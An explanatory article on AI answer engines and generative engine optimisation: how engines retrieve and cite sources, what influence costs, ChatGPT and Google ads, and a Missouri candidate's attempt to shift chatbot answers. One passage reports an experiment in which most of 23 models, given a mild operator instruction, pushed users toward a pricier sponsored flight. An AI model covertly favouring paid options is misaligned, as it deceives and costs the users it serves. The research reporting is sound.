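# Do AI answer engines change who can afford to shape public knowledge?

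## How answer engines find and cite sources

An answer engine is an AI system that replies to a question with a written answer, usually after searching the web, and may cite some of the pages it used. Some engines are standalone chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Others are part of ordinary search, such as Google's AI Overviews, which put a written summary on the results page. Before these systems appeared, people with questions about politics or medicine mostly chose among search results or read the press, and anyone who wanted to influence the answers tried to influence search rankings or journalists. Governments, companies and campaigners now try to influence the engines as well. Whether that helps people without money depends first on how an engine chooses a few sources for each question.

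### One question, step by step

Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat, ran in a 2026 primary for Missouri's state legislature. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when a chatbot was first asked whom voters should support, it named his opponent, Tanya Lakins, and gave her focus on small businesses as the reason. Lloyd was also focusing on small businesses. After he published a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, the chatbot's next answer leaned towards him. This is weak evidence that the page changed the answer, since the same question can draw different answers on the same day, but the case is a useful example for tracing how answer engines find and cite sources.

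An answer engine may not search the web at all. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, whether the model searches depends on the question. If it doesn't search, it writes from what it learned in training. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites work by Schulte and colleagues in which ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of repeated runs. They used a small set of Swiss queries, so the percentage will not carry over to Missouri. Still, in any run without a search, a page that Lloyd put up last week cannot affect the answer. Google's AI Overviews also appear on only some searches. Xu and colleagues, also cited in Martinez's survey, found them on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

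When the engine does search, the model rewrites the question into several queries, a process Google calls "query fan-out". A page can therefore be selected because it answers a query that no person typed. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. For the Missouri question, the queries might pair each candidate's name with "small business" or "endorsements".

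In the next step, retrieval, the engine picks pages for the model to read. Google uses its ordinary ranking systems for this, and a page qualifies only if Google has already indexed it and could show it as a normal search result. Google therefore tells website owners that search engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of making pages rank higher, still applies. But Kirsten and colleagues audited 4,706 queries in the United States and Germany and found that 53% of the domains cited in AI Overviews were missing from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% from the top hundred. Fan-out probably explains part of this difference, because the engine ranks pages for its own queries as well as for the reader's.

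The model then reads selectively. OpenAI lists three actions: running a search, opening a page, and finding a passage within a page. Only some of the retrieved text reaches the model before it writes, and developers who build on OpenAI's system can adjust the amount. Finally, the model writes the answer and links some of its statements to sources. OpenAI notes that these links show only the most relevant references and that the model often consults more pages than it cites. A page on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, could supply most of an answer's information about Lakins without being cited.

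Martinez writes a source's chance of a citation as a product of three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(engine searches) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

Suppose the engine searches in 42% of runs, retrieves Lloyd's page in half of those, and cites it in 40% of the runs that retrieve it. His page appears in about 8.4% of answers. Suppose he then rewrites the page so that the engine cites it in 60% of the runs that retrieve it, but the rewrite makes the page harder to find, and retrieval falls from a half to a third of searches. The page still appears in about 8.4% of answers. A consultant who measured only the citation rate after retrieval would report a 50% improvement. Much of the argument about generative engine optimisation (GEO), the work of making a page or a name appear in AI answers, depends on which of these rates someone has measured.

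### Model memory and retrieval

A source can shape an answer through the model's memory or through retrieval. Developers train a model on an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web by crawlers (programs that visit pages and save them), and the model can then state a good deal without looking anything up. Early chatbots had only this memory, so their answers about current events became outdated almost immediately. With retrieval, the model reads pages when a user asks a question.

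New text usually reaches an engine's answers much faster through retrieval than through the model's memory. Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbot answers for political clients, timed how long new text on Wikipedia took to reach a chatbot's answer and got about 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times. That was a single experiment by a firm with a product to sell, and a new page on an obscure website may well take longer because engines monitor Wikipedia closely. Retrieval can also be slower by design, since OpenAI lets developers switch off live web access and limit the model to stored copies of pages. A model's memory changes only when a developer trains or updates the model, typically a matter of months, and until then neither new errors nor corrections on the web affect it.

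What a model learned in training also affects what it retrieves, because it draws partly on that knowledge to write its search queries. A name that was common in the training data can appear in the queries, while an unknown name has to turn up in the results without being searched for. Lloyd was well known in his community but almost absent from the chatbots' answers. Any effect his remedy had came through retrieval, so it would disappear whenever the engine answered without searching.

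### Mentions and citations

A mention is a name that appears in the answer, with or without a link, and a citation is a link to a source. If an answer praises Lloyd and links to a local newspaper's profile of him, Lloyd gets the mention and the newspaper gets the citation. A model can mention a name from memory alone, but it normally needs retrieval to provide a working link. Martinez distinguishes a further effect, which he calls absorption, in which a page contributes facts or phrasing to the answer whether or not the engine names or links to it.

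Candidates and shoe companies want answer engines to mention them, while publishers that depend on visits to their sites want links. A propagandist may prefer that the engine absorb a claim into its answer without citing the source, since readers then have no clue to where the claim came from.

Answer engines sometimes cite pages that don't support the sentence beside the link. Liu and colleagues audited four engines in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that needed support, and that 74.5% of citations backed the statement they accompanied. Those engines are now old, and one, NeevaAI, has closed. In newer work that Martinez reviews, Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 separate claims to be insufficiently supported, using an automated checker that agreed with human assessors 95.6% of the time. The two studies measured support differently, so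 their results don't show whether citations have become more reliable.

### Compared with a newspaper and a page of links

| | Newspaper | Page of ranked links | Answer engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the sources | Reporters and editors | A ranking system, then the reader | A ranking system, then the model |
| What reaches the reader | One article, quoting the few people the reporter chose | About ten results on the first page, each in its own words | One text, with links to a few pages |
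| What the reader can check | The byline, the named sources, any later correction | Every page in full, next to its rivals | The linked pages, but seldom the pages that the model read and did not link |
| Do two readers see the same thing? | Yes | Broadly, though rankings shift | Often not |

An answer engine compares several accounts and settles on one, which readers of a results page do for themselves. Companies that build products on AI search tools may also limit the sources in ways the reader cannot see. OpenAI lets these companies restrict results to as many as 100 domains or block as many as 100, and its sample code for a medical question allows five health sites and excludes Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That may be sensible for medicine, but it also means a developer can remove a source from one product's answers with a line of code.

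Answer engines often use different sources when asked the same question again. Schulte and colleagues put the same questions to four engines over 45 days. Of the sources that appeared in either of two runs, only about 34% to 42% appeared in both, and runs within the same day overlapped no better. Kirsten and colleagues found that AI Overviews two months apart shared 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results. People can't look up what an engine showed others the way they can look up an old newspaper, so a rival, regulator or fact-checker has to ask the same question many times and estimate what others saw.

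Readers do not often check sources. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found, in a March 2025 analysis, that people who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not. In a survey across 27 countries, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that 4% of people "always" or "often" go on to the original story from AI chatbots, against 19% from search and 17% from social media. The 4% understates how often chatbot users click through, because it is a share of all respondents, including those who never use a chatbot for news. Only 9% use one for news, so about four in nine of those users say they click through regularly. They are also more likely than search users to give verification as their reason, although people overstate good habits in surveys.

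### What "shaping public knowledge" means

Here, shaping public knowledge means changing the answer that a typical asker receives. A typical asker puts the question in ordinary words to a widely used engine and gives it no special instructions. Answers vary from run to run, so the useful measure is how often a claim or name appears over many runs, and a single screenshot is weak evidence. The definition includes absorption, where a claim reaches the reader with no link. It excludes traffic, which is a matter of income, and whether the reader believes the answer.

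In a nine-country survey for the Reuters Institute, 75% of people who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Only 21% gave greater reliability as a reason for using it, while most used it for speed and convenience.

### How many people ask

Simon reported that 51% of people across six countries used standalone AI systems weekly. The most common purpose was getting information, which 38% had used AI for in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. This included 24% who had researched a topic and 18% who had asked factual questions. Only 9% had used AI for news. More people see AI answers without seeking them out, and 57% had seen one in search results that week. In the United States, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey from August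 in which 59% of adults said they saw such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier.

Surveys disagree a little on whether more Americans are getting news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide, with 1% calling AI their main source, but Press Gazette noted from the same survey that use was not rising in Britain or the United States. Pew's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9%, while 65% never do. Pew's looser "at least sometimes" may include occasional users whom a weekly question misses. Search remains much more common as a way to get news. *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* (Reed, 2026) found that seven in ten American adults get news through search engines at least sometimes.

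Estimates of how many Americans get election information from AI vary widely. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed in October 2026 were using chatbots for this purpose, equivalent to a little over 20 million people. Caucus AI's estimate is similar, at least 16 million voters, but includes those who read AI answers on search pages. Cameron Hickey, who heads the National Conference on Citizenship, gave a much higher figure. He told Reuters, in a story that ran as The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, that some 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. His figure may cover any past election, while Pew asked only about the current one, and Pew publishes its questions and methods. The 8%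 is the safer number for deliberate use of chatbots, but it probably understates how many voters saw an AI answer about the election, since search-page summaries also reach people who never opened a chatbot.

The largest audience for AI answers is people who ask ordinary factual questions or run a search. Chatbot news and election advice get most of the attention. Their audiences are still small but, in most surveys, growing.

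### Who competes, and what they might expect

Three groups compete for a place in these answers. Governments have official websites and statistical offices, sometimes state broadcasters, and in some cases covert operations. Firms have marketing budgets and can hire agencies that specialise in GEO. Independent researchers and small publishers, from a lone academic to a local newspaper, often know the most about a narrow subject but have the least money to spend on getting found. Political campaigns appear in many of the best-documented cases, and their resources vary widely. Lloyd edited his own website, while a richer campaign can pay consultants to publish hundreds of pages.

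Observers disagree about who will benefit, and more than one view could be right. Some expect small actors to gain, because an engine can use a good page from anyone to answer a narrow question precisely. Others expect established names to gain, because engines draw on the press coverage and reference works in which those names already appear. Governments arguably gain most, since they can publish free material in bulk and in many languages for years without needing readers or revenue. Many publishers fear that those who produce knowledge will lose regardless of who is cited, because readers who are satisfied with the answer never make the visit that would have paid for the work.

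## What it costs to be found through search, the press and AI answers

Publishing a web page costs almost nothing, and the engines do not charge to consider it. Google says it accepts no payment to visit a site more often or rank it higher. Any public website can appear in ChatGPT search, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, but owners who want ChatGPT to summarise a page should let OpenAI's search crawler visit it. They control this through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. The costs come later, because many pages compete for the few places in each answer.

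### Prices on the three routes

Most published prices for GEO come from agencies that sell it. *How Much Does Generative Engine Optimization Cost in 2026?* (Fields, 2026), written for the agency WebFX, gives a range of $1,500 to more than $50,000 a month. *How Much Does Generative Engine Optimization (GEO) Cost?* (Balaji, 2026), written for the agency TripleDart, gives the same range, but this is weak confirmation because each agency can read the other's website. These are asking prices, and clients may negotiate lower ones.

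Advertising prices are a little more certain. OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know What 'Good' Looks Like* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that clicks were costing between $3 and $22 and that OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the gap. An agency's guide, *ChatGPT Ads Pricing in 2026* (Shvaya, 2026), puts ordinary search ads on Google at $1 to $50 per click.

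| Route | What the money buys | Price | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Crawling and ranking by Google | Nothing | Google |
| Search | Technical audit and repair of a website | $2,000–$8,000, once | Seller (Balaji) |
| Search | Continuing SEO work, for a firm that also pays $1,500 a month for GEO | $7,500–$15,000 a month | Calculated from a seller's rule of thumb (Balaji) |
| Search | One click on a Google ad | $1–$50 | Seller (Shvaya) |
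| Search and press | One article or link on a respected site, won through outreach | $500–$3,000 | Seller (Balaji) |
| Press | Digital public relations retainer | $2,000–$8,000 a month | Seller (Balaji) |
| Press | One press release over a commercial wire | About $100 to well over $1,000 | Rough magnitude only |
| Press | One sponsored article | Hundreds of dollars on a small site, tens of thousands in a national title | Rough magnitude only |
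| AI answers | Appearing in ChatGPT search | Nothing | OpenAI |
| AI answers | GEO agency, small business | $1,500–$5,000 a month | Sellers (Fields, Balaji) |
| AI answers | GEO agency, medium-sized business | $5,000 to $15,000 or $25,000 a month | Sellers (Balaji lower, Fields higher) |
| AI answers | GEO agency, large business | $15,000 or $25,000 to over $50,000 a month | Sellers (Balaji lower, Fields higher) |
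| AI answers | One page written for engines to cite | $300–$1,500 | Seller (Balaji) |
| AI answers | Monitoring software | $50 to over $1,000 a month, or $6,000 for the largest clients | Sellers (Fields; Balaji for the top figure) |
| AI answers | One click on a ChatGPT ad | $3–$5 suggested bid, $3–$22 in practice | OpenAI; Osmundson |

The SEO figure in the table needs explaining. Balaji advises companies to spend 10% to 20% as much on GEO as they spend on search. By that rule, a company on the cheapest GEO plan would spend $7,500 to $15,000 a month on search, which seems a lot for a start-up, so the rule probably suits firms that already have large search budgets. Still, it shows that an agency selling GEO treats it as an addition to SEO. The technical work is largely the same for both, and Balaji says a company with a strong search operation needs much less new spending.

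Balaji also breaks down a GEO budget, with 30% to 40% going to writing and 20% to 30% to digital public relations, which seeks online coverage and links. At least half the money therefore pays for work that companies were buying before answer engines existed. The main new expense, at 10% to 20%, is software that tracks how often the engines mention or cite the client.

A public relations retainer is a monthly fee for pitching stories to reporters, who can ignore them. The client pays for the effort, as with generative engine optimization (GEO). With a sponsored article, the outlet sells the space and guarantees publication, normally with a label. An advertiser in ChatGPT can choose to pay only when someone clicks.

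### Advertising beside AI answers

When OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, only large companies could take part. Digiday put the minimum commitment at $250,000, according to Search Engine Journal, while *What ChatGPT ads actually cost in 2026*, by the advertising vendor Thrad, gives $200,000. Both say the minimum later fell to $50,000, and Thrad says OpenAI removed it on 5 May, when it opened a self-service system. Over the same period, the price of a thousand views fell from $60 to as little as $25. Thrad now lists a minimum of $25 a day in the United States, which buys about six clicks at $4 each. Shvaya was still quoting the $50,000 minimum in June, so sellers' guides may be out of date.

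By 31 August, ChatGPT's ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI describes the share from small and medium-sized businesses as "material". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, counted 63 countries open to advertisers by 24 September.

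OpenAI chooses among eligible ads with a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by a relevance rating, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a local museum bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, and a national retailer bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4. The museum scores 2.4 and the retailer 2.0, so the museum wins and pays $2.50 (2.0 divided by 0.8). OpenAI has not published its exact formula, but any such weighting helps a small advertiser whose offer closely fits the conversation. A richer rival can still win by bidding more.

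Advertisers cannot reach some users or place ads on some subjects. OpenAI does not show ads to users on its Plus, Pro or business plans, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. When the test began, it also barred ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and its current advertiser guide still refers to sensitive contexts where it keeps ads out. According to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, Google puts no ads inside overviews on subjects including finance, healthcare and politics, although ads above and below them go through the ordinary auction. These rules probably protect readers from bad medical and political advertising. They also mean a candidate like Lloyd, or a charity with advice about vaccines, has to compete for unpaid mentions in the answers that matter most to its cause.

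People outside Google cannot easily work out what an ad inside an AI Overview costs. A Google executive told Digiday that the company prices these ads in the same ways as its other search ads. Advertisers cannot target AI Overviews, opt out of them, or get separate figures for ads shown there.

Google has also begun to sell space inside the answer. In May, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of Highlighted Answers. When AI Mode, Google's conversational search, lists recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip, the list can include a paid entry. Google labels it "Sponsored" and adds a product explanation written by its Gemini model. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) described paid listings in the middle of AI-written responses. An ad below a ChatGPT answer leaves the answer unchanged, but a reader who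 misses the label in AI Mode may mistake a paid entry for one of the engine's own recommendations.

### What money cannot openly buy

No major engine openly sells a place in the unpaid part of an answer, but the companies' commitments differ in what they cover. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and wrote that the company "will not accept money to influence the answer", in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists user intent, relevance and recency among the factors that decide which search results ChatGPT presents. Payment is not on the list, but omitting it is less explicit than promising that it never affects citations.

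Google's commitment covers crawling and ranking. It should also cover retrieval, since AI Overviews use Google's ordinary ranking systems to find pages, but it does not mention how the model then chooses which of those pages to link. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the broadest promise, saying in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will carry no ads and that advertisers will not influence its responses. Perplexity began testing ads in 2024, then phased them out and has no plans to bring them back, according to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*. In May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reviewed the companies' documents and found that those with ads were labelling them and keeping them separate from the answer.

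Outsiders cannot inspect the systems, so they have to take much of this on trust. The models would not necessarily resist a change of policy. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models a mild instruction to favour a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request from the user, which few travellers would think to make, could undo most of the effect. The best request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero with two OpenAI models.

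The experiment shows how models behave when an operator steers them, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI or Google does so. Both have a commercial reason not to. In an Ipsos poll cited by EMARKETER, 63% of American adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. A researcher could test for hidden influence by comparing how often ChatGPT recommends its advertisers' products on free accounts and on Plus or Pro accounts, which carry no ads. But the two groups may use different models, which would make a difference in recommendations harder to interpret.

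Companies can still pay to change the sources that AI engines use. Balaji includes "Wikipedia work" and editorial placements in the cost of GEO. Fields describes how Thompson Tractor, a client, won coverage in the sources that Google's AI Overviews were citing, and reports a 136% rise in its visibility there. This is the agency's own account, with no comparison to show what would have happened without the campaign. None of this spending breaks the engine companies' promises, because the money goes to agencies and not to them.

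### The information subsidy

The communication scholar Oscar Gandy described a similar arrangement between companies and newspapers in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982), and called it the information subsidy. Reporting takes time and money, and a company or ministry takes on part of that expense when it hands over a finished story, complete with figures and a spokesperson to quote. A reporter on deadline is more likely to use that story than one that needs two days of digging. The newspaper fills its pages cheaply, and the source gets its own version of events into print. Berkowitz and Adams later widened the term to cover anything a source gives the media to gain time or space, according to *Characterizing the (Perceived) Newsworthiness of Health Science Articles*.

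Not everyone can afford to give such help. According to *Media Coverage of Alcohol Issues*, a case study from Ireland, reporters depend on institutions that supply a steady flow of news, which in practice means large organisations with money for regular press releases and press conferences. Corporations and governments therefore get more of their views into the news, and their names make a story seem credible and objective. Researchers sometimes benefit too, because journal staff often write press releases about new articles in the form of news stories. Gandy did not think of information subsidies as a tool for the powerful alone, and *Toward a Political Economy of Framing* (Gandy, 2016) discusses how to deliver them in support of policies against inequality.

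Gandy was writing about people, so applying his idea to machines is an analogy. An answer engine can read a page in moments, so a source gains little by saving it time and more by making its material easy to access. An engine can use a free page with a clear answer near the top more easily than a long report behind a paywall. This gives organisations that can afford to give their material away, including those with government contracts to do so, an advantage over publishers that need to charge. Some publishers instead receive licence fees from AI companies, but Foundation's *The Complete Guide to OpenAI Partnerships* notes that a deal with OpenAI does not guarantee citations.

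The analogy also has limits. A reporter can recognise a lobbyist's name or ring a rival for comment. A model may sometimes discount a self-interested page, but outsiders cannot predict when. More important for costs, a published newspaper article stays in the archive, but an engine may choose different sources each time someone asks, so whoever supplies the material has to keep it current. Because engines draw on news coverage, a press release that becomes a newspaper article can influence both the newspaper's readers and people who later ask an engine about the subject.

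### A formula for the yearly cost

A simple formula brings these costs together:

yearly cost = becoming known + (pages × cost per page × renewals per year) + monitoring

Becoming known covers anything that leads other people to write about a source, including public relations, reviews and journal articles. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) suggests that niche websites may benefit from investing in positive reviews on sites the engines often cite. Renewals per year is the number of times the owner writes or rewrites each page in a year, so a page written once and left alone counts as one.

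AI lowers the cost per page. A model can draft a competent explanatory page in minutes, and Balaji says AI is pushing down agencies' production costs. The saving is smaller for pages that need original data, expert review or legal approval. If competitors all use cheaper drafts to publish more pages, each may have to publish more just to keep its place.

AI may raise the other costs. Balaji reports that brands that appear consistently in answers tend to publish or refresh their content within 90 days, which would mean about four renewals a year. The agency gives no data, and researchers are still working out how quickly the pages that engines cite turn over. The formula overstates the cost of renewal if updating a page is cheaper than writing it. If each update costs a fraction f of the first version, the multiplier for r renewals falls from r to 1 + f × (r − 1). If an update costs a quarter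 as much as the original, a $600 page with four renewals costs $1,050 a year instead of $2,400.

Monitoring answer engines costs more because their answers vary so much between runs. In the earlier example, Lloyd's page appears in 8.4% of answers. If he asked the question ten times, he would have a 42% chance of never seeing his page and might wrongly conclude that it never appears. A hundred runs would give an estimate with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Tracking 50 questions on four engines with a hundred runs each takes 20,000 answers for a single measurement. Ordinary search rankings also change, but a few checks give a much better picture of them.

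It is harder to predict how cheaper writing will affect the cost of becoming known. When anyone can produce a competent page, engines have to rank pages by something else, and coverage by third parties is an obvious candidate. If engines use it, cheaper writing will make a reputation more valuable and probably more expensive to acquire.

### Three illustrative budgets

The figures below are invented, but the cash prices for the firm and the large organisation fall within the ranges Balaji quotes. The researcher's time is priced at $50 an hour.

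| | Independent researcher | Mid-sized firm | Large organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming known | $4,000 | $48,000 | $96,000 |
| Pages | 6 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost per page | $500 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Renewals per year | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Total for pages | $6,000 | $96,000 | $400,000 |
| Monitoring | $1,800 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Yearly cost | $11,800 | $156,000 | $556,000 |
| If AI halves the cost per page | $8,800 | $108,000 | $356,000 |
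| If renewals and monitoring then double | $13,600 | $168,000 | $616,000 |

A hydrologist who studies flooding on one river might write six plain-language pages about it and pay a $2,000 open-access fee, which a journal charges so that anyone can read an article free. Many journals charge nothing, while a few of the most prestigious charge more than $10,000. Universities and funders often pay the fee for researchers they support, but an independent researcher usually has to find the money or ask for a waiver. She could also post a draft on a preprint server at no charge, though reporters may treat it more cautiously than a published article.

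The rest of her budget is unpaid time. She spends 40 hours talking to reporters and answering enquiries, ten hours on each version of each page, and three hours a month putting questions to the engines by hand. That comes to 196 hours, or about five working weeks, not counting the years of research behind the pages. Her accounts would show only the $2,000 she spent in cash, which makes reaching the public look very cheap. The firm and the large organisation pay people to do the same kinds of work, so nearly all their costs appear in their accounts.

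If AI halves the cost of writing, the large organisation saves 36% and the researcher 25%, because pages make up more of the organisation's budget. The gap narrows slightly, with the organisation spending 40 times as much as the researcher instead of 47. The organisation could use its $200,000 saving to publish another hundred pages, whereas the researcher saves 60 hours. If cheaper writing leads everyone to renew their pages twice as often and check the engines twice as much, all three end up paying more than they did at the start, as the last row shows.

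The researcher's result depends mostly on the first term. Her $4,000 assumes that a journal article and some conversations with reporters are enough to make her known. If she also had to buy the cheapest digital public relations retainer in Balaji's range, at $2,000 a month, her yearly cost would roughly triple to $35,800. Many independent researchers could find five weeks a year for the work, but few could add $24,000 in cash. Whether she needs the retainer depends on how readily engines use a good page by someone hardly anyone else has written about.

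## The view that small actors can now be heard cheaply

People who expect small actors to gain think the engines will use the hydrologist's pages even if she doesn't pay a retainer for publicity, and some evidence supports this view.

Supporters of this view argue that Google's ordinary ranking favors established sites because it treats links from other websites as a sign that a page is worth showing, and those sites have collected links for years. A newcomer with a better page may still rank below them, and winning links through outreach is expensive. But the model in an answer engine reads the retrieved pages and can assess whether a paragraph answers the question without using links. Kirsten and colleagues found that more than half the domains in AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results, which fits this account but doesn't show that those sites were small.

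Fan-out should also help small actors, because the engine's queries are often narrower than the reader's. Thousands of pages discuss small-business policy, but very few discuss small business and the Democratic primary in one Missouri district, so a single clear page on that could be the best match. Small actors also face less competition from some news outlets. In WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, a group that recruits young progressives to stand for office, says that chatbots rarely use news articles behind a paywall and are more likely to cite local news than national. *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief* (2026), from the campaign-technology investor Higher Ground Labs, reports that long, detailed pages do well with models even when few people would finish them. Someone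 with a lot of knowledge and little money can now draft such a page with AI in minutes.

A large campaign budget does not guarantee a high place in AI answers. Tom Steyer, a billionaire, spent more than $200 million of his own money in California's 2026 primary for governor and finished third. Stocktonia, a Californian news site, describes a case study in which Run for Something found that AI answers ranked him sixth on working-class affordability, the cost of living and education funding. The answers often cited Reddit threads. Run for Something offers a tool for influencing such answers, so it has a reason to stress their importance, and nobody knows whether the rankings reduced Steyer's vote. The case also doesn't show what the same money would have achieved if he had aimed it at the sources engines use.

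### The founding experiment

The idea that engines reward good text over reputation goes back to the paper that gave GEO its name, *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023), presented in 2024 at KDD, a data-mining conference. The researchers built a benchmark of 10,000 questions, including real Google and Bing searches, debate topics, and essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford. For each question, they collected the text of Google's top five results and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write an answer from it, with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again. They ran this comparison on 1,000 of the questions.

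Their main measure was a page's share of the answer, with more weight on words near the top:

visibility = Σ (words in sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences)) ÷ total words in the answer

A page's score adds up the words in the sentences that cite it, and pages cited together split a sentence's words equally. In a ten-sentence answer, the last sentence counts about 41% as much as the first. The researchers then rescaled the scores to total 100% across all the sources in an answer.

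An unaltered page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised that to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 40%". Adding statistics gave 25.2%, smoother prose 24.7% and citing sources 24.6%. A more authoritative tone helped less, at 21.3%. Stuffing the page with words from the question, an old SEO trick, cut its share to 17.7%. In a test on Perplexity, adding quotations raised a page's share by about a fifth.

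Another of the paper's tests matters more for small actors. Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once and recorded how each page's visibility changed according to its rank in Google's results.

| Rewriting method | Ranked 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing sources | −30.3% | +2.5% | +20.4% | +15.5% | +115.1% |
| Adding quotations | −22.9% | −7.0% | +3.5% | +25.1% | +99.7% |
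| Adding statistics | −20.6% | −3.9% | +8.1% | +10.0% | +97.9% |
| Smoother prose | −2.0% | +5.2% | +3.6% | −4.4% | +2.2% |

The fifth-ranked page roughly doubled its share with three of the methods, while the top-ranked page lost between a fifth and a third of its share. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that small creators struggle to get links, but that a model working from the text does not rely on them. They conclude that GEO could help "democratize the digital space".

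The table supports a narrower claim, because a page that starts with a small share of the answer can double it and still trail. If the first-ranked page had 40% of the answer and the fifth had 7%, the changes in the top row would leave them with about 28% and 15%. The fifth-ranked page was also hardly obscure, since Google had already put it on the first page of results. Of the three probabilities set out earlier, the experiment fixed those of a search and of retrieval at 100%, so only the last could vary. Haines, who helps little-known candidates for a living, told WTOP that a campaign still has to show up in traditional search before its wording can matter.

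The design also excluded the effect of money. Each site had one page and received one rewrite, so no site could publish fifty pages or hire someone to get it mentioned elsewhere. The engine could not check what the rewrites added. In one of the paper's examples, the rewrite added a claim that the use of robots had risen by 70% to a passage that had contained no figure, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Adding figures can therefore help someone who makes them up as well as a careful researcher who already has them.

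Later work is more skeptical of the headline figure. Martinez calls it a maximum on one metric in one configuration, and *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) tests the gains on the open web rather than on fixed sets of pages.

### Dustin Lloyd's website

Lloyd's case, in which a chatbot switched its recommendation to him after he added a page to his site, includes the steps the experiment left out. He worked from a report by CampSight, a tool from the Run for Something Action Fund, the sister organisation of Run for Something. According to The Straits Times, the report rated his website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia as lacklustre and suggested posting threads on Reddit. He told the reporters that editing the chatbots' output had been easier than he imagined. He has not published what he spent, but in the Stocktonia article he called the tool "very affordable for a grassroots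 candidate", and the page would have taken him an evening or two.

One limit on what the case can prove is noise. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* summarises a September study by the Center for Campaign Innovation, which collected 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 candidates for Congress. When the researchers asked the same chatbot the same question about a candidate again, the answer's favourability rating matched only 66% of the time.

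In the same study, campaign websites appeared in 55% of the answers, which is encouraging for candidates who have little besides a website. But answers that cited a candidate's own site were no more favourable than the rest. Lloyd's page could plausibly have supplied facts that the engine lacked, such as his interest in small businesses, without making the engine more likely to recommend him.

The other limit is the size of the audience. Lloyd lost the 4 August primary to Tanya Lakins by 2,380 votes to 782, according to the unofficial count in Clay County's *2026 Primary Election Summary* (2026). If those voters had resembled the adults Pew surveyed in October, about 250 of them would have asked a chatbot anything about the elections, too few to close the gap of 1,598 votes even if Lloyd had won them all over. His defeat doesn't show whether the page changed the answers, but better answers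 could have made little difference in that race, at least this year.

### Who pays for the monitoring

Lloyd's effort was cheap partly because someone else had paid for the monitoring, and CampSight spreads that cost over hundreds of campaigns. The tool runs chats in real browser sessions and can simulate different kinds of voter, such as a single mother worried about child care or a retiree who depends on Social Security. It then compares the answers with the candidate's own account and lists the sources behind them. Run for Something (2026) announced the launch on 26 June and said CampSight had already analysed more than 300,000 conversations. Divided evenly among the 400 or so candidates the group planned to endorse this year, that would be about 750 each, far more than Lloyd could have run by hand.

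Run for Something says it wants to give low-budget candidates tactics that only big campaigns normally have. Its staff spent close to a year building the tool. According to co-founder Amanda Litman, quoted in Stocktonia, they found that for a while, chatbots asked who was running for the Senate in Mississippi left out the Democrat because they had found no well-structured information about the race. Fixing an omission like that costs little once someone has noticed it. Candidates outside a network like this one have to notice it themselves, and so does the hydrologist, unless a university or scientific society offers researchers similar help.

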